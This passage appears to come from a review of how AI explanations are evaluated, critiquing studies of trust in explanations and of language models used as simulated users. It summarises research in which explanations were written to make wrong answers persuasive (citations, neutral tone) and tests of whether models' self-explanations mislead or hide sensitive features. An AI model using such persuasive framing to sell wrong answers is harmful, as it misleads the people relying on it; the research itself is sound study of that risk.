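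Participants did not have to act on their trust by accepting or rejecting an answer, and their pay did not depend on being right. The paper defines trust as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but the sample question asked people how much they trusted the explanation. Someone might give a well-sourced explanation a 5 and still choose a different answer in an exam. The ratings are evidence of how plausible people found the explanations, but their link with reliance is an assumption.

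The researchers had also filtered the explanations. Small language models checked that each one used the assigned framing, and one of these models rated how much an average person would trust it. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated explanations, and any that contained invented reasoning, after checking them by hand. This probably removed more bad explanations of wrong answers than of right ones, since a language model told to defend a wrong answer sometimes writes that its reasoning supports a different answer, and such explanations got the lowest rating. A real attacker could filter explanations in the same way, so the design suits a study of deliberate deception. But because of the filtering, the results don't measure how convincing a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are.

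### Hard questions and unfamiliar fields

The overall averages conceal large differences between questions. On easy questions, people gave wrong answers 3.69 and right answers 4.98. On hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points (p = .009). A language model had rated the difficulty of each question. The results also varied by field:

| Field | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
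|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physics and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues attribute this to a difference between fields. In fields that depend on facts, an explanation can sound authoritative, while in those that depend on logic or interpretation, people can follow the argument and find the flaw. But history exams contain plenty of facts, and people were best at spotting wrong answers in history. It seems at least as likely that participants knew more about history than about medicine or management. This would fit the results for difficulty and the much larger gap among people who relied on their own knowledge.

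Citations and statistics raised trust more consistently than the other framings, and a neutral tone generally raised it more than flattery or sympathy. The paper's advice about particular combinations is less well supported. The highest-ranked combination, which used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual formatting, received 0.91 points more trust for wrong answers than for right ones. But each of the 126 possible combinations had an average of only about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones. With so few ratings, a gap of that size could easily be chance, especially since it is the largest of so many.

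Wrong answers lowered trust more among older and better-educated people. Trust fell by 0.56 points among people with a bachelor's degree and by 0.19 among those with some college education or an associate degree. It fell by 0.14 among the 84 people aged 18 to 24 and by 1.07 among those over 65, but only five people were over 65. The significance tests for these comparisons treat every rating as independent, although each person gave 40, so the p-values are too small.

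Trust also declined slightly over the session, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40. The researchers report a much steeper fall, to about 2, after people had detected ten wrong answers in a row. But they counted a wrong answer as detected whenever someone rated it 3 or lower. People who rate everything low will have long runs of "detections" followed by another low rating, so this fall doesn't necessarily mean that experience made anyone more sceptical.

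### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The researchers wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest varied.

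Five groups of 25 people saw a model's answers. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against it. The arguments came from a second model, which had no part in producing the answers and argued for every answer, right or wrong.

The paper's main measure is what it calls false trust, the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong. Its acceptance rates also give the discrimination of each group:

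| Material shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In these figures, false trust is highest for the answer alone. They therefore don't support the claim Palod and colleagues make in their introduction, that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In a footnote, they attribute the result to participants lacking the knowledge to judge an answer on its own, which would mean that the explanations helped participants to judge it.

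People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation than without one, and the reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided arguments. The abstract, however, describes two-sided arguments as the only material that really improved this ability. Both the two-sided arguments and the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper states that only the two-sided arguments had this effect.

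Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 percentage points. The precision and recall figures in another of the paper's tables imply slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers: 53.3 per cent for the answer alone, 58.4 for the one-sided argument, 55.2 for the trace and 46.9 for two-sided arguments. On these figures, the trace also raised acceptance, by about two points, but discrimination between right and wrong answers is still lowest without an explanation.

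False trust also depends on how often the AI is right, which is another weakness of the measure. Half the answers in this study were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have had a false trust of 50 per cent. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust for the answer alone would have been 9 per cent instead of 47. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers don't have this problem, provided that people's behaviour doesn't change with the AI's accuracy.

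### What the significance tests can settle

Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. People shown two-sided arguments accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers, compared with 52 of 96 for people shown the answer alone. The reasoning trace raised discrimination by 14.8 points compared with the answer alone, but the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points, even if every judgement is treated as independent.

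The paper's regressions compare every other group with the one that saw two-sided arguments, so they don't test the introduction's claim that a trace or a one-sided argument was worse than no explanation. Two of the 12 comparisons on how people judged the answers were significant. People who saw the one-sided argument had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017), and people who saw the answer alone had 0.72 times the odds of judging an answer correctly (p = .032). Neither result would remain significant after a correction for 12 comparisons.

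Even these two results look more precise than the data allow. With about 100 judgements in each group, the standard error of such a comparison is at least about 0.29 on the logarithmic scale that these regressions use, but the reported interval for the one-sided argument implies a standard error of 0.23. With 0.29, p would be about .055, and the same calculation gives about .11 for the second result. The paper's simpler comparisons also suggest less certainty. The difference in accuracy between two-sided arguments and the answer alone was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero.

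People's ratings of the explanations diverged from their accuracy, as in the studies of ratings. In 83.0 per cent of cases, people said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. A different model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards, so it could not have described that process. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. However, they rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

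Two-sided arguments remain a reasonable idea. The pilot study with beer reviews gives them limited independent support, because highlighting both sides increased agreement with wrong verdicts less than highlighting one side did. It is less clear why the arguments would help. In one example from the paper, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half, without identifying any in the solution. Objections like these could be raised against any answer, so they may only make readers more cautious. A control group that saw objections written for a different problem would show whether the content of the objections mattered.

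Such an experiment would need to be much larger. With eight problems per person, researchers would need 80 to 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point difference in discrimination. They would need around 180 to detect the difference of about seven points in how often people accepted wrong answers.

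## Simulated users in place of people

Few research groups can recruit several hundred people for every explanation method they want to test. Most user studies therefore cover only a handful of methods with default settings, and researchers often choose them because they are popular, as Chen, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). A simulated user, a program that takes a person's place, costs little and can work through every combination of method, setting and data set. Researchers have used both machine-learning models trained for the task and general-purpose language models given instructions in a prompt.

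### Agents trained on explanations

Chen, Johnson and colleagues train a machine-learning model, called the agent, on the information that a participant would see. The researcher first builds a data set that pairs this information with the right answers. For forward simulation, one entry might contain a person's age, job and education, LIME's weight for each, and the income class that the task model predicted. The agent learns to predict the answer from these entries, and the researcher then tests it on entries it was not trained on. The researcher repeats this to score each explanation method, then takes the most promising methods into a study with people.

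Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation. In the second, agents had to judge whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. Entries in this task could come from different models, so an agent could not memorise one model's behaviour and had to learn a general way of reading the explanations. In the third, agents had to detect a fault in a model's training data, such as missing values that had all been replaced with the average. They compared the agents with participants in earlier studies, including Hase and Bansal's, and in a new study of their own. When two explanations led to clearly different scores for agents, they also did so for people.

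In an invented example, agents score 95 per cent with explanation A and 70 per cent with explanation B, while people score 80 and 60. Both groups do better with A, so a researcher who could test only one explanation on people would choose well by relying on the agents' ranking. But a researcher who expected people to match the agents' score with A would overestimate their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, and they advise researchers to disregard small differences between agents, which may not carry over to people.

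A match between the simulated and human rankings is also weak evidence when only a few methods are ranked. Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching the human ranking. The human ranking may also be uncertain, as in Hase and Bansal's study.

An agent's score indicates whether an explanation contains enough information to work out the answer. A low score is more informative than a high one. If an agent with plenty of training can't find the answer, people will probably struggle too, unless they have knowledge the agent lacks. If the agent succeeds, people may still overlook the information or misread it. Some of the agents' success in the forward task may also come from label leakage, because they received the explanation of the same case whose output they had to predict.

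These agents also can't respond to layout or wording, because they receive an explanation as a list of numbers. They could learn to ignore unhelpful numbers, so a test with them would probably have missed the harm that visible coefficients did in the apartment experiments.

### Language models as participants

A language model needs no training for a new task, and it can process the same instructions and prose explanations that a person would read. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, call a language model used this way a "user-LLM". As evidence that simulated users can approximate people, they cite De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found a strong correlation between the results of the two. Like a matching order, a strong correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves agree, because the correlation can be perfect even if every simulated score is 20 points too high. *ConSim*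 presents simulated users as a large-scale approximation, not a replacement for human studies, that can help researchers decide which of those studies are worth paying for.

The *ConSim* protocol tests concept explanations of text classifiers. An extraction method first finds patterns in the numbers inside the classifier and treats each one as a concept. The researchers then describe each concept in words, either by listing the five words that activate it most or by matching it to a label that another language model proposed. Finally, they calculate how much each concept contributes to the classifier's outputs. For example, the simulated user might read that a concept with the words "teeth", "clinic" and "oral" counts strongly towards the class "dentist".

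The prompt has up to three parts:

1. The initial phase describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. The learning phase gives example texts with the task model's outputs, and may add the concepts behind each output.
3. The evaluation phase gives new texts, without explanations, and asks for the task model's output on each.

The researchers can find out what each part of the prompt adds by leaving parts out. One version contains only the task description, and another adds the general list of concepts. Three other versions include examples, either with no explanations, with the general list, or with both the list and the concepts for each example. The score with examples alone is the baseline for the last two.

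The simulated user's own knowledge is harder to remove. Two of the tasks were sorting biographies by occupation and film reviews by verdict, which language models can already do. If the prompt names the classes, a language model can do the task on its own, as Ana did with her film reviews. Hiding the class names makes this harder, because the simulated user must then infer from the examples what "Class 3" means. Bin Rawshan and colleagues took the same precaution in their mushroom task.

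Simulated users let researchers run the test on a scale that no study with people could reach. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and tested 24,560 combinations of data set, task model, explanation method and prompt for about seven dollars.

Some combinations are much harder than others, so the researchers treated each setting as a vote between methods rather than simply averaging the scores. If method A scores higher than method B in 60 of 100 settings, lower in 30, and the same in ten, each tie counts as half a vote for both, and A wins by 65 to 35. A method's rank depends on how many of the others it beats or equals in these votes. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a model's internal activity as a sum of parts that can't cancel one another out, came first overall. Singular value decomposition did better on several standard metrics but produced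 concepts that were less useful for predicting the model, much as the most faithful heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' study were not the most useful.

A vote doesn't measure the size of each win, so a method could come first by winning narrowly almost everywhere. The researchers also compared average accuracies, and most differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant. They repeated part of the work with two Gemini models as simulated users and report that the rankings were consistent. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but it is weaker evidence about people, because language models from different companies learn from similar text and may interpret a list of five words in similar ways. A 2026 replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined the method more critically.

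### Normalized simulatability gain

*ConSim* ranks explanation methods. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests how informative language models' explanations of their own answers are. A task model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A simulated user sees the question and answer, then predicts what the task model will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

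The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain. A simulated user that is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most five points, however good the explanation, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest one possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a simulated user predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09, the largest possible gain is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations cut the number of mistakes from 30 to 21, or by 30 per cent. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent also gives 0.30, because it too removes three in ten mistakes. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations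 made predictions less accurate. When accuracy without explanations is close to 100 per cent, a few answers can change the score a great deal.

The choice of follow-up cases also affects the result. Random edits can make a text incoherent, and edits by a language model can produce a patient with medically impossible features. For most tasks, Mayne and colleagues instead used real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. They drew 1,000 pairs of an original and a follow-up from each of seven data sets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. Five language models acted as simulated users for 18 task models, and each score is an average over the five simulated users.

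All 18 task models' explanations helped on average. The raw gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalized gain from 0.11 to 0.37. These six models cover the whole range:

| Task model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
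| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

In the Qwen family, larger models' explanations generally helped more. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, and the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. These scores are averages, and results differed greatly between tasks. The normalized gain was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions considerably worse (−0.30).

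A task model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers asked two of the models each question many times. A simulated user that always predicted the model's most common answer would have had a normalized gain of 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 0.36 and 0.35, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction for both models.

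### The score depends on the simulated user

Dividing by the largest possible gain is meant to make scores comparable when simulated users start from different accuracies. It does so only in part. The last column here follows from the two before it:

| Simulated user | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 |
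| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |

The two strongest simulated users gained about five points and the others about 11 or 12, and the normalized gains also differ. The two strongest made far fewer predictions, so a different mix of questions may explain some of the difference. The five simulated users ranked the task models fairly similarly by how helpful their explanations were, with a coefficient of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. The measure is therefore better for comparing task models than for stating how much an explanation helps in general. Mayne and colleagues did not test how much an explanation would help a person.

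There is reason to expect a different result with people, because part of the gain came from correcting a tendency of these language models that people may not share. Without explanations, the simulated users too often predicted that a small change to the case would change the task model's answer. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers assumed that the model would repeat its earlier answer, and people who assume this don't make the error that the explanations reduced.

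### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help the simulated user even if it reveals nothing specific to the task model. It could remind the user which features usually matter in heart disease, or make the original answer seem more certain. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model, which belonged to a different family and had given the same answer.

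In every family, the task model's own explanations gave a higher normalized gain than borrowed ones. The gain was 0.36 versus 0.32 for the GPT-5 models and 0.35 versus 0.33 for the Gemma models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had joined recently, while Sonnet's listed her low salary, junior post, age and education. The two models gave different answers to a follow-up in which she had worked there longer and had more education. All five simulated users were right with the task model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

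Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, which an outside observer of their answers lacks. Part of the advantage might come from the reasoning trace that some models produce before they answer, but the Gemma models had a small advantage without producing one.

The swap also shows that most of the benefit does not depend on such access. Borrowed explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain from the model's own explanations. The remaining difference, roughly one extra correct prediction in 100, may not require introspection either. A model whose training has linked education with staff turnover could mention education in its explanation and give it weight in the next case, without access to how it reached the first answer. The experiment shows that a model's own explanation contains some information specific to that model, but not how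 the information got there.

Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. But an explanation can help with prediction without being faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading summary of the bail model, for example, could also have earned a high score.

### When every simulated user was wrong

For each task model, the researchers also measured how often all five simulated users made the wrong prediction after receiving the explanation. They call these explanations highly misleading. Across the ten models for which they report it, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7 per cent.

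In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained its choice by citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. In the follow-up, the men and women had changed places. The principle implies that the car should again continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

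The figure of 5 to 15 per cent is an upper limit on how often an explanation misled all five simulated users, because it includes cases in which some or all of them were already wrong without the explanation. Still, their mistakes were far from independent. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the simulated users were wrong about 18 per cent of the time on average, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have been wrong together in about one case in 5,000. Either the explanation, an assumption that all five shared, or an erratic answer from the task model misled them together.

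Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were hiding the influence of sensitive features. In the income task, changes to education or occupation raised the risk that all five would be wrong, but changes to race, sex or age did not. They conclude that the failures occurred mostly because it is hard to describe how the relevant features affect an answer. But the models had no obvious incentive to mislead in these tasks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they had one.

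### People and simulated users on the same questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth compared people and language models directly by having both predict the same answers. Explanations raised the accuracy of the 28 human volunteers by only two percentage points. Averaged over three task models, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker language-model judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

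These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers' much smaller ones, because the rules differed. The volunteers had to guess every time, while the judges could decline, and declining counted as a wrong answer. Explanations made the judges decline less often, which raised their scores even when their guesses were no better.

This is clearest for follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question. One original asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, and the follow-up asked the same on the supposition that the sea was 4,000 metres higher. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the weaker judge's results on such questions were as follows:

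| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 40.6% | 76.4% |
| Correct, out of the questions it guessed | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 33.8% | 64.5% |

The judge's overall score rose by 31 points, but the accuracy of its guesses rose by only one. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, it would have scored about 63 per cent without explanations and 76 per cent with them, a gain of 13 points. The same calculation for the stronger judge reduces a gain of 19 points to about 6. On this kind of question, the volunteers improved from 36 to 40 per cent. The judges may well have benefited more than people did, but by much less than the published averages suggest.

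The way the researchers changed the question also affected people and judges differently. Adding a relevant fact produced the volunteers' largest gain, six points. With GPT-4's explanations, it produced the smallest gain of all seven kinds of change for both judges. The stronger judge, which already did well on these questions without an explanation, gained only one or two points. Each of the volunteers' scores comes from 100 predictions, so the order of their gains could be partly chance. But these results don't support using judges to decide which questions are most informative for people.

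Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, here the tendency to predict that the task model will repeat its first answer. Explanations generally reduced it, most of all when the first answer was factually wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. In those cases, both judges predicted the first answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often with GPT-4's explanations. Hong and Roth regard this as a correction, which it is only if the task model also changed its answer, because the judge has to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations instead made simulated users stay with the first answer more often. Which bias an explanation corrects evidently depends on the test and the simulated user.

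The most direct evidence on whether judges resemble people is how often the two made the same prediction. Hong and Roth report that the weaker judge agreed with the volunteers on 60.1 per cent of questions without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. The stronger judge agreed with them on about 57 per cent in both rounds, averaged over the seven kinds of question, so the more capable language model was no better a stand-in for people.

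Agreement of 57 to 60 per cent between people and judges is not much above the 50 per cent that random guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. It is also close to what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, a person who is right 61 per cent of the time and a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time would agree on about 57 per cent of questions (0.61 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.57). The overall figure therefore gives little reason to think that the judges made the mistakes that people make. A researcher who wants to find explanations that mislead people needs a simulated user that makes those mistakes.

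The averages also combine very different results for different types of question. When explanations were present, the weaker judge agreed with people on 82 per cent of questions with an added fact but only 30 per cent of those with a reversed assumption. For the stronger judge, the figures were 48 and 60 per cent.

### Two kinds of simulated user compared

Trained agents and prompted language models do not always favour the same explanations. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini to predict how three small language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains in exactly correct predictions across the three models, in percentage points.

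| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten in smoother prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Smoother prose did not make the evidence more useful. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain. In the paper's example of a case where it helped, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage does not mention the office in the follow-up question, which nearly gives away the answer. Mayne and colleagues asked follow-up questions about a different patient or employee and found that the Qwen models' short explanations were more useful than their raw reasoning, which was about five times as long.

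As a second test, Hong and Roth trained small "student" models to imitate the task models, with or without explanations in the training material. This resembles the older approach with trained agents, except that the student gets no explanation when it makes its predictions. The two tests ranked results similarly for step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement was weak or negative for explanations in fixed templates. These correlations are rough because they come from only three task models and two ways of scoring, but they suggest that an explanation can help a program that has it in the prompt without helping one that has to learn from it. People in Hase and Bansal's forward test were closer to the program that has to learn, since they had to apply what they remembered.

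### Simulated users in conversation

Researchers who study chatbots also replace people with language models, and they have compared the two more thoroughly. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models and judge them. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person from a profile. The simulation recovered the broad ranking of the four models, but it matched people's individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people did, and were swayed more by an answer's position on the screen.

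These results, like the evidence on explanations, show that a simulation can get an overall order right while getting many individual responses wrong. But researchers who test an explanation want to know how seeing it changes people's behaviour, and a simulated user can match people's average behaviour yet react to a change differently than people do.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies to a chatbot with replies that a language model wrote in their place. The replies came at points in real conversations where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulated user, a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each. It responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes disputed an endorsement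 of the claim it was supposed to defend. Language models also assigned the study's labels, which adds some uncertainty, and the conversations were not a random sample.

Other language models changed their behaviour more like real users did, though several pushed back much more often overall. Showing examples of real replies to the main simulated user brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements.

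## How simulated users can be misled

Simulated users often make different predictions from the people they replace, but their scores can also be wrong for other reasons. A simulated user can predict a task model's outputs without having learned anything about it. An explanation can also change the simulated user's score in ways unrelated to how well the explanation describes the model.

### Answering the question directly

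Poché and colleagues repeated the *ConSim* experiments with four other simulated users. They tested written rationales and LIME word weights as well as concept explanations. The task models sorted news stories by topic, film reviews by verdict, biographies by occupation and short messages by emotion. For each run, Poché and colleagues picked 40 texts, half of which the task model had classified correctly. They used 20 as examples and 20 as test questions.

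One prompt contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so a simulated user could learn nothing about the task model from it. On several data sets, simulated users given this prompt still correctly predicted more than 70 per cent of the task model's outputs.

The even split between right and wrong outputs should have prevented this, since a simulated user that always gives the true class scores only 50 per cent. In general,

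score = ½ × (share of right outputs matched) + ½ × (share of wrong outputs matched)

To score 0.7, the simulated user must have given the same wrong answer as the task model on at least 40 per cent of the texts that the model got wrong, even if it matched every right output (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7). If it matched only 90 per cent of the right outputs, it must have matched half of the wrong ones.

The most likely reason is that the same texts are difficult for both the simulated user and the task model. A surgeon's biography that is mostly about teeth could lead almost any reader to answer "dentist", and choosing texts that the task model got wrong will pick up cases like this. Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the data set's labels. Balancing a test therefore exposes someone like Ana, who judged films and ignored the model, only if her mistakes are largely unrelated to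 the model's.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, answering directly lowered the score instead. All four simulated users gave the true verdict more than 90 per cent of the time when given only the class names, and adding examples or explanations made little difference. They matched the task model on 45 to 53 per cent of reviews.

### Small gains and one reversal

The researchers compared each prompt that contained explanations with an otherwise identical prompt without them. Concept explanations appeared in three versions of the prompt, and the other two kinds appeared in one each. The table shows which differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

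| Simulated user | Concepts (three prompts) | Word weights | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Higher in all three | Higher | No clear difference |
| Gemma 4 12B | Higher in two | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lower in two | Lower | Lower |

Even the statistically significant gains were small. The first three simulated users scored about 64 to 68 per cent on average with every prompt, and concept explanations generally added one to three points.

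Llama 3.1 8B did worse with explanations. Poché and colleagues suggest this is because it was the weakest of the four simulated users, and note that the results look much more consistent without it. But a researcher who had used only Llama as a simulated user would have concluded that explanations do harm.

The layout of the prompt also affected the scores. The researchers rewrote the original *ConSim* prompt to put each example next to its label and explanation, replace symbols such as "++" with words such as "highly supportive", and ask for one prediction at a time. The new version contained the same texts, outputs and explanations, but Qwen scored significantly higher with it in eight of ten comparisons.

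The ranking of explanation methods was more stable. As in the original study, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition came near the bottom. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once, came first. But with the class names visible, their average lead over the other concept methods was only 1.3 to 1.8 points. Researchers can therefore reproduce a ranking even when the differences between methods are too small to matter to a user.

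### The shortcut hypothesis

Poché and colleagues propose that the gains are small because simulated users rely mainly on what they already know about the task and change their predictions only slightly in response to explanations. They call this the shortcut hypothesis.

Two results are consistent with simulated users relying partly on what they already know about the task, rather than on the explanations. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77 to 90 per cent of texts, even when one version gave only the class names. Explanations helped most on a set of online comments whose labels are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where knowledge of the task is less useful.

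For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for dentists included the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition produced a concept with the words "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class "dentist". The first concept is much easier to connect with dentists, but Qwen averaged 71.2 per cent with both methods.

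The researchers also explicitly told Qwen to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even where Qwen would disagree with them. This generally lowered its scores, so the problem wasn't just that Qwen had misunderstood the instructions.

Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that simulated users ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little that a language model didn't already know. A small net gain can also result from larger changes in both directions. If explanations correct nine predictions in 100 and spoil seven, the score rises by only two points, although 16 predictions have changed. Changes like these would be consistent with the level of agreement between prompts.

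The simulated users were also fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. The texts came from well-known data sets that were probably in the models' training data. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it might also be better at the task and so need one even less.

### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation that treated each class as a concept. For example, the explanation for "surgeon" was that the concept "surgeon" had contributed. When the class names were visible, this changed Qwen's average score by 0.2 points compared with no explanation, which could be chance. When the names were hidden, it raised the score by 13.8 points and beat every real method,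 scoring 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder.

The explanation had revealed that the label Class 0 meant "surgeon", so Qwen could again sort the biographies on its own. Banning class names from explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words such as "teeth" and "clinic" also reveal the class.

This makes the results for real methods hard to interpret. The two gaps imply that the sparse autoencoder beat having no explanation by about 11.6 points when the names were hidden. When the names were visible, the differences between methods, and between each method and no explanation, all rounded to two points or less. Most of the 11.6-point gain therefore probably came from learning what the labels meant. A ranking based on hidden names may mainly reflect how clearly each method's words identify the classes.

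### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Researchers had already tried to correct for another form of label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer. For example, a model asked what marathon runners risk by pushing themselves too hard might answer "exhaustion" and explain that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a language model called T5 as the simulated user. They trained it to predict a task model's outputs from the question and explanation together, and during training they randomly removed one or the other. It could then make three predictions for each case:

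1. from the question and the explanation
2. from the question alone
3. from the explanation alone

If the third prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The benefit of an explanation is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction from the question alone into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is then

LAS = ½ × (average benefit of leaking explanations + average benefit of non-leaking explanations)

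Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the simulated user makes 56 correct predictions from the question alone and 76 with the explanation, an average benefit of 20/80, or 0.25. For the other 20, it makes 12 correct predictions from the question alone and 11 with the explanation, an average benefit of −1/20, or −0.05. The unadjusted gain is 19 points, but LAS is ½ × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.10, or 10 points.

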